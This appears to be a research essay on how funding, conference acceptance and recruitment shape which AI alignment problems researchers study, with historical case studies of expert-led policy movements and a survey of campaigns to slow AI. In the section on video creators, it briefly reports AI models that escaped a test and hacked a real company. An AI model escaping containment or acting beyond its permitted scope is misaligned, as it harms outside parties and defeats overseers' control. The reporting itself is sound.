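Funders can influence what people study without rejecting any proposals, because organisations have an incentive to choose work they expect funders to support. PIBBSS runs a fellowship for researchers from other disciplines, such as biology and physics. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a donor worried that the organisation was moving from unusual, exploratory research towards mainstream interpretability. The donor accepted that this might make fundraising easier but thought it would be a mistake, because the field needs a place for "weird ideas". The shift is one person's impression, but Coefficient Giving is by far the largest donor, so an organisation that misjudges its preferences has few other sources of funding.

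Funding also goes to research areas that produce striking results. Single neurons in a language model rarely correspond to single concepts, but in 2023 interpretability researchers found that combinations of neurons often do. They trained smaller AI systems to map these combinations. Tens of millions of dollars then went into interpretability, according to *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Over the next two years, researchers found problems with the method. Teams that mapped the same model got different results, and a combination that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. For practical tasks such as lie detection, the maps generally did no better than simpler methods.

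*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering during 2025 and turned to problems whose solution would directly make advanced AI safer. Loyalty did not keep the team on its original agenda. However, the team chooses new problems partly by where its existing skills give it an advantage, so an early choice of speciality still affects what people work on after the original plan fails.

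### Which topics do conferences accept?

Newcomers also need publications. At the end of one MATS cohort, more than 60% of fellows saw their publication record as an obstacle. The three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accept a fifth to a third of submissions. A fellow who wants a paper there therefore has reason to choose a problem that reviewers will recognise and that can produce a result they can check.

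A 2026 classification covers all 55,794 papers that these conferences accepted from 2019 on. A language model read each title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classed 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety, gave each of these one of 17 topics, and scored how central safety was to the paper.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
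|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The 2026 row leaves out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. The number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, the first full year in which researchers could publish finished work responding to ChatGPT and GPT-4.

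These are some of the 17 topics, with totals for all years.

| Topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% |

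Adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models withstand deliberately misleading inputs, was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022. Interpretability overtook it in 2023. The four largest topics make up 73% of the papers.

The low figure for control is misleading because the classification excludes preprints, reports, workshop papers and blog posts, where much of the research on control appears. OpenAI's mentors offer control projects at MATS, SPAR has a label for them, and Redwood Research has built much of its work on the subject. The classification also misses much of the work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what makes something an agent, which MIRI pioneered and which its supporters mostly discuss on forums. Papers that reviewers rejected are missing too.

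Assigning each paper only one topic adds another distortion. A paper on how to watch an untrustworthy AI agent could count as control or as monitoring, a topic with 53 papers. The classification is therefore much better evidence of how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning than of what alignment researchers work on.

### Is the founders' hold loosening, or is the label widening?

The same project searched the full text of the safety papers for known safety organisations and funders, and a language model checked each match. MATS led the most papers, with 48, followed by Mila, the Montreal institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, with 46, and Google DeepMind with 42. Mila's figure is probably too high, because the model was more likely to label a nonprofit as the leader than a company. If every affiliation counts, Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on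 51.

Researchers credited Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, in 120 safety papers at the conferences. The next most credited philanthropic funders were the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8. Credits among charitable funders are even more concentrated than the field's budget as a whole. But the 120 papers are only about 5% of the safety papers, so about 95% credited no grant from the field's largest donor.

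Most of the growth has come from people with no visible tie to the field's own institutions. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a tie to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text did, or 16%. Nine papers are too few for a reliable starting point, but the share was also higher across all years before 2026, at roughly 450 of 1,329 papers, or about a third. The search may miss around a tenth of the ties, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to 17 or 18%.

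One explanation is that alignment has become an ordinary research subject, which people take up without a fellowship or a grant from the founders' circle. Another is that researchers now describe work they would have done anyway as safety. The classification used the same criteria for every year and kept fairness and general reliability separate, so its definition did not widen. But the language model classified papers from their titles and abstracts alone, and a researcher who wrote about "robustness" in 2019 may describe much the same experiment as "safety" in 2026.

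Relabelling is most likely in alignment training, adversarial robustness and red-teaming, which together make up 45% of the papers. Companies need these methods to sell reliable products, and researchers can work on them without any opinion about extinction. But the search for ties understates the older network's influence, since a MATS alumnus who is now a doctoral student with a government scholarship would count as an outsider.

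The founders' institutions clearly lead a much smaller share of the published work than they once did. It is less clear how much influence their ideas have lost, though the published data could help answer this. If the share of papers with ties to the field has fallen just as steeply among the papers that score highest for safety, relabelling can't be the main explanation. Citations would also help, because a researcher who has really taken up the founders' problem should cite earlier work on it.

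Little of the conference literature is about MIRI's own agenda, and MIRI may be partly responsible. In a comment on John Wentworth's essay *The Field of AI Alignment*, a researcher MIRI had supported argues that when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach was hopeless. If so, the founders also influenced newcomers' choice of topic when they gave up.

### Wentworth's case that newcomers choose easy problems

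*The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) is a postmortem that compares alignment researchers to a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth thinks most researchers work on problems that are easy to make progress on and avoid those that humanity has to solve to survive superintelligence. He doesn't try to prove this, but refers sceptics to earlier essays and asks how the field got into this state.

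His main answer is selection. Imagine two graduates who join a programme such as MATS. Alice works on how to get an AI to report what it really knows, even when it could deceive every sensor people use to check. After some months she correctly concludes that she is making no progress and moves to policy work. Bob works on debate between AI systems and gets small but presentable results. The results encourage him and funders renew his grant, although nobody can measure whether his work has made humanity safer.

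This effect could be strong. Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and that at each grant renewal 20% of the first group and 80% of the second continue. After two renewals, two people still work on hard problems and 32 work on easy ones, or 94% of those who remain. The rates are invented, but the result doesn't require anyone to prefer easy problems. It would be the same if the easy problems were the right ones to work on, a possibility that Wentworth acknowledges.

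Selection also affects which theories labs adopt. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to human-level AI and consults two safety thinkers. One believes alignment is very hard and rules out racing, while the other's views could, with some effort, be used to justify racing. In his scenario, the company makes the second thinker's view its official position, adjusted to suit the company even better.

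Wentworth's other, psychological explanation is that newcomers who reach the core of a hard problem often see nowhere to start, turn away within seconds and only later find a reason for doing so. They may decide, for example, that solving an easier version is useful progress, or that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. He sees no point in arguing against these reasons, because people will find new ones.

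### How did empirical researchers reply?

Many commenters thought Wentworth had mistaken good judgement for cowardice. One later reviewer of the essay wrote that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation, since working on a problem that nobody can make progress on is a poor use of time. Others objected to his example, arguing that no theorem shows that debate must fail, and that a researcher who abandons a method at the first theoretical objection may miss a combination of imperfect methods that works.

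The history of AI provides a stronger reply. Today's AI came from scaling up neural networks, which some specialists in language and vision had for years dismissed as shallow pattern matching that avoided the real problem of intelligence. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and an important paper on how models improve with size attracted almost no attention when it came out. On this view, people can't reliably tell in advance which easy-looking work will lead to progress on the hard problem.

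Wentworth answered that most research in any field is poor, so his complaint is about which work becomes popular. He wants to know whether a result will still apply once researchers have solved the rest of the problem and AI systems have changed. He considers most interpretability work poor, but he conceded that it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if researchers had about ten times as much time as remains. Interpretability, which he thus partly exempts from his criticism, is also the largest topic in the conference data.

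Critics also turned the charge against the theorists. One commenter argued that the field's biggest error was waiting too long to experiment on real models, because early theory relied on loose analogies with evolution and on simplifications such as unlimited computing power. A defender replied that mainstream machine-learning theory makes similar simplifications. Another critic argued that the theorists' lists of core problems all differ, so most of the theorists must be wrong about what the hard part is. A researcher determined to work on the hard part could therefore spend years on an irrelevant question, and this critic thinks such misdirected work has probably harmed the field as much as streetlighting.

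That objection is the most serious one, because theory gives slow and uncertain feedback. But experiments can also mislead. Nanda and colleagues warn that it is easy to do interpretability research that makes no real progress. They recommend that researchers name an important intermediate goal and then choose a measurable task that tracks progress towards it. This approach responds to Wentworth's worry without giving up experiments, but it works only if the task does track the goal.

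### Would different recruits choose harder problems?

Wentworth blames effective altruist student groups, which he considers the main source of recruits. He thinks these groups recruit fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, who don't know enough to see how to approach the hard problems. He would recruit people at about the level of a physics postdoc, mainly because they know enough applied mathematics to borrow methods from other fields. He has tried to train less experienced people and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He also wants the new recruits to form a largely separate community, so that they don't return to easy work for the rewards the present field offers.

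A commenter with knowledge of MATS's figures disputed the diagnosis. Only about 20% of fellows in its previous four or so cohorts had been undergraduates, and about half were working professionals. In the latest round, student groups were the sixth most common source of applicants, after personal recommendations, posts on X, introductory courses, LessWrong and 80,000 Hours. These figures show that MATS fellows are more experienced than Wentworth assumed, but not where they first heard of alignment. Respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2023 career survey named university groups as an influence more often than anything else.

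Wentworth also has little evidence about physicists, and it comes mainly from his own conversations and from ILIAD, a theory conference whose participants already wanted to work on such problems. One commenter asked whether anyone had checked that physics postdocs get further with these problems than other people, and nobody has published such a test. Another thought the rarer requirement was a willingness to stay confused for a long time. Darwin and Einstein both went years without publishable results on their main questions.

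Few newcomers can do that. Junior researchers in the discussion described a "paper grind", in which they keep producing papers after the first has shown that they can do research. One was happier after stopping, but said that short grants had delayed the decision because they require visible progress. A physics doctoral student who wanted to help found only one lead, MATS, and feared that it would mean working on tractable problems rather than important ones. Some commenters recommended going anyway, for the mentoring and the arguments with other fellows. Another thought the programme would drain the student's energy and instil a habit of choosing fundable topics.

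The commenter with knowledge of MATS's figures defended the fellowship but agreed that new researchers apply for competitive grants too early, and hoped to offer some of them one or two years of unconditional funding. In the numerical example above, requiring one renewal instead of two would leave 40 people on easy problems and ten on hard ones. Easy problems would still have 80% of the researchers, but hard problems would have five times as many people as they would after two renewals. Funders would have to accept that most of the ten may never produce anything, and would have little evidence for choosing whom to support.

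Courses could also easily introduce students to more research approaches. A commenter complained that BlueDot had dropped its module on agent foundations and that three of the five articles in a short course on why alignment is difficult were about training models with human or AI feedback. Students who take only that course may never learn that another approach exists. Adding a short reading would correct this, but it wouldn't create mentors or jobs for students who then wanted to pursue that approach.

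Beliefs about how soon AI will surpass people also affect the choice of what to work on. One commenter argued that if this happens within about five years, researchers should stay close to current methods, because AI companies won't adopt a completely new approach in time. Wentworth also thinks time is short, but concludes that people should go straight to the hard problems. Physicists who already know the mathematics could start sooner than students, but if they need ten years, as Einstein did, their results may come too late to influence how companies build superintelligence.

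## What do policy movements need from researchers?

A movement that wants laws on AI could get six kinds of help from researchers: a diagnosis of the problem, credible testimony, workable demands, staff, money and public numbers. It may depend on researchers for some of these and be able to supply the rest itself.

A diagnosis explains what is causing the harm. People can often work this out for themselves when the harm occurs where they live. In *Impure Science*, Epstein (1996) mentions the residents of Woburn, Massachusetts, who gathered their own evidence on the health risks of toxic waste. But nobody can see the ozone layer thinning without instruments, so a movement against that kind of danger has to start from scientists' work.

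Testimony has to come from people whom officials and journalists believe. A movement can rely on sympathetic experts or train its own members, which takes longer. Any group can write demands, but it usually takes technical knowledge to write one that an official could carry out and that would reduce the harm.

Most policy movements can find their own staff and money. They mainly do organising, legal work and publicity, which require only a few technical advisers, and researchers seldom have money to give. In AI, however, research and policy groups share some donors. In 2023 Open Philanthropy was funding staff for several leading senators on AI policy, according to *Go Mobilize*, a study of what AI campaigners could learn from protests against genetically modified (GM) crops. A policy group can therefore be independent of researchers but still depend on the researchers' donors.

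Alignment researchers are too few to give a policy movement mass public support. The field has a few thousand people at most, while a single rally for a nuclear freeze in 1982 drew nearly a million.

### Do experts or organised citizens move policy?

The political scientist Peter Haas gave the best-known account of how experts influence governments. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, describes epistemic communities, which are networks of professionals with recognised expertise in an area of policy. Their members share four things:

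- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem
- standards for judging evidence
- a practical aim of improving policy

Networks of experts gain influence when policymakers are uncertain. A minister who doesn't understand a problem can't tell which policy would serve the country, or even the minister's own career, and often realises this only after a crisis. Experts then explain the causes and the likely results of each option, which lets them rule out some options before politicians choose. If members of the network also take posts in ministries and international bodies, their view of the problem can last long after the crisis.

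Haas doesn't claim that experts always get their way. Politicians sometimes consult them to justify a decision they have already made, or to have someone to blame later. When experts split into factions, politicians tend to settle the matter on political grounds.

Haas also separates epistemic communities from interest groups and social movements, whose members share values but not necessarily beliefs about causes. If new evidence undermined the experts' causal beliefs, he expects they would withdraw from the debate, whereas an interest group would carry on. This is a flattering view of experts, who have reputations to protect. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most later research on the idea looked only at groups of scientists, usually in single cases. A single case can show how experts influenced one decision, but not how often experts fail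 to influence decisions.

Other theories start from organised constituencies, such as voters, workers or consumers, who can reward or punish decision makers. Resource mobilisation theory, which became prominent in the 1970s, is about what enables such people to act together. Schurman and Munro (2006), in *Ideas, thinkers, and social networks*, write that one might expect a lasting movement to need popular support, money and organisation, powerful allies and some victories. On this view, experts are one resource among many. Schurman and Munro think this leaves out where a movement's ideas come from. They borrow Thomas Rochon's concept of a critical community, a small network of thinkers who develop a new view of a problem. Unlike Haas's experts, who help the policy establishment work better, a critical community opposes it.

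Haas's theory predicts that governments will act when experts agree and have access to officials, even if few citizens take part. If constituencies matter more, we would expect governments to act when organised groups grow stronger, whatever most experts think.

### Ozone protection

In 1974 Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, two chemists at the University of California, published evidence that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. CFCs were then common in spray cans and refrigerators. About a year later, according to NJIT's *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion*, Johnson Wax, America's fifth-largest producer of aerosol cans, stopped using CFCs and Oregon banned CFC aerosols. A national ban on most such aerosols followed in 1978.

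These early steps required little sacrifice, since regulators considered most spray cans a frivolous use of CFCs. Du Pont, the largest CFC producer, denied that there was a problem. Other uses grew so fast that by 1984 CFC production was higher than before the ban. That year the British Antarctic Survey detected the ozone hole, according to a timeline from Bass Connections, a Duke University programme. Governments signed a framework convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, in 1987.

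In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas (1992) gives much of the credit for the ban to an epistemic community that gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped both write their policies. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart based on his account, lists Rowland, Molina and several NASA scientists as members, along with Richard Benedick and John Negroponte of the US State Department. Counting officials as members makes the theory easier to confirm, because a network that includes diplomats is bound to have some influence on diplomacy.

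Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, instead treats companies as the central actors, because the solution was mainly technological and they controlled the technology. The treaty's later history gives this view some support. Governments had much more trouble phasing out methyl bromide, a pesticide that also damages ozone, so a scientific case and a treaty were not enough on their own.

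The demand to restrict CFCs addressed the cause of the damage. Governments restricted them, and the amount in the atmosphere is now falling. Citizens' groups also pressed governments and companies to act, but without the scientists they would have had nothing to campaign about.

### The nuclear freeze

Randall Forsberg, who started the freeze campaign, was a researcher herself. She had begun as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm, where she learned that talks on a full nuclear test ban had failed because the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets would accept only three. She wondered why they hadn't settled on five. In December 1979 she proposed to a meeting of peace groups that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She later told Time, in *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, that the goal had to be "simple, effective and bilateral"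 to involve people.

The freeze proposal spread through towns, churches and unions. In November 1980 it won in 59 of the 62 towns in western Massachusetts that voted on it. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation that helped run the campaign, took it to Vermont and says that 17 towns there backed it in 1981. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* reports that 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings did so in 1982. Petitions gathered 2.3 million signatures, about one for every hundred Americans. In the autumn of 1982 the freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it, and support averaged 72% in polls the next year.

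Scientists and doctors gave the nuclear freeze campaign authority. Physicians for Social Responsibility and the Union of Concerned Scientists warned the public about nuclear war, and Carl Sagan and Linus Pauling endorsed the freeze. Former officials also endorsed it, including William Colby, who had run the CIA. Their support helped when President Reagan suggested that foreign agents were behind the movement, a charge for which the FBI found no evidence.

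A freeze resolution passed the House of Representatives but failed in the Senate. Reagan won re-election in 1984, and his government never negotiated a freeze. Wittner nevertheless calls the freeze movement a success. In April 1982, a month after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that nobody could win a nuclear war. He later agreed to large arms cuts with Mikhail Gorbachev, who credited doctors, scientists and antiwar groups with influencing his thinking.

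Wittner is sympathetic to the movement, and nobody can tell how much would have changed without Gorbachev. The best evidence of the movement's influence comes from an opponent, Reagan's national security adviser Robert McFarlane. He recalled setting up a group of officials from several departments to fight the freeze because he feared it would cost the government votes in Congress and perhaps the election. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that an American epistemic community, a network of experts, had already played a key role in spreading the idea of nuclear arms control.

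Forsberg's demand fitted the problem fairly well. It would have ended the arms race, but it would have left existing weapons in place and needed Soviet consent, which American voters couldn't secure.

### AIDS activism

AIDS activists began with a grievance they knew at first hand, that patients were dying while experimental drugs went through years of trials. Many of the activists belonged to gay communities that already had political organisations, money and many professionals. The best-known group, ACT UP, formed in 1987 and at first directed its anger at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs in the United States.

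Some ACT UP members then taught themselves the science. Mark Harrington, who was writing scripts for a film company, stayed up one night listing the words he didn't understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. Iris Long, a pharmaceutical chemist with 20 years' experience, trained new recruits. ACT UP wrote a 35-page handbook on how drug approval worked before more than a thousand people demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters in October 1988. Two weeks later, its negotiators took a short list of priorities to a meeting with the agency.

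AIDS activists' best argument appealed to researchers' own interests. Trial organisers assumed that patients would enrol only if they had no other way to get a drug. Martin Delaney, a San Francisco activist, replied that desperate patients were already sharing pills, cheating to get into trials and dropping out when they discovered they were on a placebo, all of which ruined the data. He argued that if people could get the drugs elsewhere, those who enrolled would be more likely to follow the rules. In June 1989 Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's AIDS research programme, adopted a plan by ACT UP members to give drugs that had passed early safety tests to some patients outside the trials.

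Activists later gained seats on government research committees and helped win faster drug approval. They also helped change who took part in the government's main network of AIDS trials. The share of new participants who were white fell from 82% in 1988 to 56% in 1994, and the ratio of men to women fell from about 13:1 to 5:1. Epstein doesn't give activists all the credit for this, but network officials acknowledged the political pressure.

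The activists succeeded partly because researchers needed them, since nobody can test a drug without patients. They had much less influence on the dispute over what caused AIDS, in which scientists didn't need their cooperation. They also still depended on researchers to find drugs that worked.

Learning the science had drawbacks too. Activists pressed the FDA to approve drugs that raised patients' counts of certain immune cells, without waiting to see whether the patients lived longer. A large trial later suggested that these counts were a poor guide to a drug's benefit. Some activists also came to think more like researchers than like patients. Michelle Roland, who went on to medical school, said she needed less expert colleagues to keep reminding her what patients cared about.

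The demands fitted the problem of slow and badly designed trials very well. But they couldn't produce a cure, and Epstein wrote in his 1996 book that there still wasn't one.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Opposition to GM crops began in the United States, soon after two California biologists developed a method of combining genes from different organisms in 1973. Some of the first critics were scientists, but most of the later ones were left-wing activists and academics. For two decades they had little money, few followers and no lasting victories. Schurman and Munro argue that the mass movement of the 1990s couldn't have happened without the case these early critics had built. That is hard to test, because a public frightened about food might have opposed GM crops on the basis of simpler arguments.

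Opposition to GM crops grew quickly in Europe after the first ones arrived in 1996, during the mad cow disease crisis. Between 1996 and 1999, it rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. The disease had nothing to do with genetic modification, but Times Higher Education's *Getting to the root of European opposition to GMOs* (2003), which describes a study by France's agricultural research institute, reports that food scares had convinced people that companies and governments would ignore health risks to protect their own interests. Most scientists viewed GM crops favourably, but this did little to reassure the public.

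*Go Mobilize*, whose writer has joined protests against AI, describes how European opposition to GM crops became policy. Several countries banned crops that the European Union had approved, and by the spring of 1999 campaigners had got all the major supermarkets to remove GM ingredients. In June 1999 five governments refused to approve any new GM crops, which stopped approvals across the Union for several years. Green parties in government helped the campaigners, as did rules that let each country act alone. By 2018 European farmers grew about 100,000 hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

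The campaign also hurt exporters. American soy sales to Europe fell from $2.1 billion in 1996 to $1.1 billion in 1999, according to The Nation's *The Politics of Food*, although part of the drop was due to falling soybean prices.

The rules were a poor way to protect health. They apply to crops modified by gene transfer but exempt those bred by irradiating seeds, which changes genes much more randomly. Greenpeace denies that scientists agree on the safety of GM crops, but EUobserver found that the statement Greenpeace relied on, which cites 37 articles and reports, left out a review of 1,783 papers. The bans and labels did much more for people who mainly objected to corporate control of farming or who wanted to choose what they ate.

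### What do the four cases have in common?

The table shows who mainly supplied each thing a movement needs.

| Need | Ozone | Nuclear freeze | AIDS trials | GM crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Chemists | Peace researchers, doctors | Patients | Activists, some academics |
| Testimony | Scientists | Scientists, former officials | Self-taught patients | Environmental groups |
| Demands | Scientists, officials | Forsberg | Patients | Environmental groups |
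| Staff and money | Governments, universities | Peace groups | Gay communities | Environmental groups |
| Public numbers | Minor role | Voters, churches, unions | Patients, protesters | Consumers, voters |

In these cases, experts had more influence on whether a demand fitted the problem than on whether it succeeded. Opponents of GM crops won strict rules even though most scientists in the field advised against them. Eminent scientists and nearly three-quarters of the public supported the freeze, but governments never negotiated one. Haas's theory explains the ozone case best, while theories of organised constituencies do better on GM crops. American critics made much the same arguments against GM crops as Europeans did, and started earlier, but the United States had no food crisis like Europe's, no Green parties in government and no mass movement until the late 1990s.

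Each group also did best where it had something decision makers needed. Patients could refuse to join trials, shoppers could avoid a supermarket, and ozone scientists had knowledge that governments lacked. The freeze campaign could threaten American politicians with losing votes, but it had no similar way to put pressure on the Soviet government.

The time to a first major success varied from about two years for ACT UP to 13 for the ozone scientists, counting from their 1974 paper to the Montreal Protocol. ACT UP was fast partly because Fauci could grant its demand without a new law. If the shorter forecasts for AI are right, campaigners would benefit from looking for demands that an agency can already meet.

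Four famous cases can't establish a general rule, especially since historians are much less likely to write about campaigns that collapsed because no expert would support them.

### How does AI differ?

AI already harms some people, but the danger that most worries alignment researchers is still in the future. People have acted on future dangers before. The United States banned most CFC aerosols six years before anyone detected the ozone hole, and the nuclear freeze campaign opposed a war that never happened. But a movement finds it harder to diagnose the problem itself when the harm hasn't happened yet. AIDS patients knew from experience that clinical trials were failing them, while nobody has experienced losing control of a superhuman AI.

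A movement could instead grow out of harms that people have experienced, such as lost jobs. It might win rules that do little about the larger danger, much as a cattle disease led to strict rules on maize. Researchers would be most useful in drafting demands that address both the existing harms and the larger danger.

Many of the experts also work at the companies that a law would regulate. Du Pont could dispute the ozone findings, but it couldn't stop NASA from measuring the atmosphere. Outsiders, however, can't test an unreleased AI model unless its developer lets them. Testimony from current and former staff is therefore unusually valuable, as are laws that require disclosure and protect whistleblowers.

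AI companies need their own skilled staff, but they don't need campaigners in the way that drug researchers needed patients. Some researchers could therefore offer a movement the threat to stop working, as well as their expertise. *Go Mobilize*, posted by charlieh943, notes that many AI researchers have joined protests themselves, and suggests that the Manhattan Project scientists who founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* are a closer parallel than Greenpeace.

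The experts also disagree with one another. AI researchers as a whole are not an epistemic community in Haas's sense, because they share methods but not values or beliefs about the danger. Alignment researchers come closer to being one, though they are divided over whether to halt development and whether to work at the labs. They may not need to agree fully. Haas allows that a school within a profession, such as Keynesian economists, can be an epistemic community, and Adler found that the arms control experts were several factions with some common ground.

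Researchers could therefore have the most influence on demands that several factions support, such as independent audits, which people in both AI safety and AI ethics often want. The two groups disagree much more about a pause in AI development. If Haas is right about divided experts, politicians will decide that question on political grounds, and a movement's voters will influence them more than its scientists will.

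## How independent of researchers are the campaigns to slow AI?

Most campaigns to slow AI began with people from the AI safety community, but since early 2026 they have relied more on professional organisers, video makers and unions. A campaign with its own organisers and crowds may still share donors with researchers, or need researchers to convince people that the danger is real.

Public campaigning is fairly new to this community. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. The money helped people get jobs at labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government, but it didn't make the public worry about extinction. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that people ranked existential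 risk lowest among possible concerns about AI.

### Campaigns that grew out of the safety community

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, and the group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to Fortune (2026). PauseAI wants a temporary pause in the training of the most powerful general AI systems. It took the idea from an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published in March 2023. PauseAI has groups in over 15 countries but has had only about $600,000 in funding since 2023.

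Some of PauseAI's leaders come from AI safety research or communities close to it. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes Joseph Miller, who leads the British group, as an AI safety researcher working on a doctorate at Oxford. Holly Elmore, who leads the American group, came from animal welfare and effective altruism. The groups' protests have been small and mostly held outside AI companies' offices.

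A shared origin doesn't give researchers control over a campaign. Elmore has become increasingly critical of the safety community. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded a separate group, Stop AI, in 2024. According to PauseAI, they did so because PauseAI's leaders wouldn't let them organise illegal protests. A Stop AI protester later climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference to insult the speaker and the audience.

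ControlAI began in 2023 as an offshoot of Conjecture, an AI startup run by Connor Leahy. It lobbies politicians and buys advertising rather than holding demonstrations, and it once hired a blimp to fly over an international summit on AI safety. Its most notable result by November 2025 was persuading members of both houses of the British Parliament to sign a statement on AI's extinction risk. Signing commits a politician to very little, but it makes the subject easier for others to raise. ControlAI's founders and its view of the problem came from the safety community, yet its published plan contains more than 500 words of criticism of Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor.

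MIRI has changed more than any other organisation in the field. For most of its history it did mathematical research on how to make superhuman AI safe. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy would now come first, public communication second and research third. MIRI's leaders no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time unless governments halted the development of smarter-than-human AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, then made this case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

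MIRI's campaign depends almost completely on researchers, because the same few people diagnose the problem, testify about it and make the campaign's demands. It has still reached politicians. Soares told the magazine Intelligencer that he used to fight for lawmakers' attention, but that when he recently visited one member of Congress, about six came in to ask how much time was left and what they should do. Mowshowitz quotes the interview in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* as a sign that such meetings became much easier after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026.

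Stop the AI Race organises marches in San Francisco. Elmore spoke at one in March 2026, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The group planned another for 17 September, past the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic to City Hall. Its organiser Max Blair told reporters that politicians and even lab chiefs were starting to push for restraint, but that the movement needed "a groundswell of public support" (KTVU's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026)). Large crowds were still rare at that point, although expert warnings were common.

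### Video makers, unions and churches

Team Human, which started in October 2026, tries to reach people through creators who already have an audience. On its *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, creators with a combined total of more than 300 million subscribers ask people to sign a statement calling for a global slowdown through international agreements. They reach fewer people than that total because many viewers subscribe to several channels. The engineer Mark Rober accounts for 83 million of the subscriptions. Subscribing to a channel is also not an endorsement of the statement, so the number of signatures would be a better measure of support.

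The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and organised a well-known 2023 statement on extinction risk, will deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Team Human's detailed demands also resemble the safety community's. It wants governments to track specialised AI chips, set up a watchdog like the one that inspects nuclear sites, and ban smarter-than-human AI until scientists agree it is safe and the public consents.

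The creators' own reasons are more varied. Of the three Team Human quotes most prominently, one mentions AI models that escaped a test in July 2026 and hacked a real company. Another wants to protect the environment and worries about critical thinking, and the third wants to fight misinformation. Only the first reason has much to do with alignment.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) aims to keep humans in charge of AI. Its endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the conservative-leaning Institute for Family Studies, along with the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI. Teachers and actors have reasons to want limits on AI whether or not they fear extinction, so the alliance depends less on researchers' arguments, although a union can endorse a declaration without asking its members to do anything.

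The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has a similar name to the declaration, is a separate body of more than 50 organisations. Its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Frank McCourt, a businessman who founded Project Liberty. Here, too, a safety organisation helped to bring the others together.

### Who founded and funds Irreplaceable?

Irreplaceable, the nonprofit that organised the National Walkout to Freeze AI, launched on 28 August 2026. Its founders were climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). But the Frame Fellowship, which trains people to make videos about AI safety, wrote that Irreplaceable "originated from the Center for AI safety".

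In the spring of 2026 Amy Kremer, a former Tea Party leader, became chair of Humans First, a campaign group that the Miami Herald describes as a spin-off from the Center for AI Safety. Humans First had been bipartisan but became conservative, and a left-of-centre organisation split off from it. *New Grassroots AI Org*, a job advertisement on Built In, sought an executive director for the new organisation. The advertisement doesn't name Irreplaceable, but its three demands are nearly identical to Irreplaceable's, and both aim for federal rules by 2030. Most likely, people at the Center for AI Safety started the project and then hired experienced organisers from other movements to run it.

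A second advertisement, *Organizing Director*, appears to come from the same organisation. It asks for at least ten years of organising experience, but on AI policy "a willingness to learn is all that is required". It also complains that the response to AI risk has for years consisted of white papers and closed-door meetings. The organisation evidently doesn't think a movement needs researchers on its staff.

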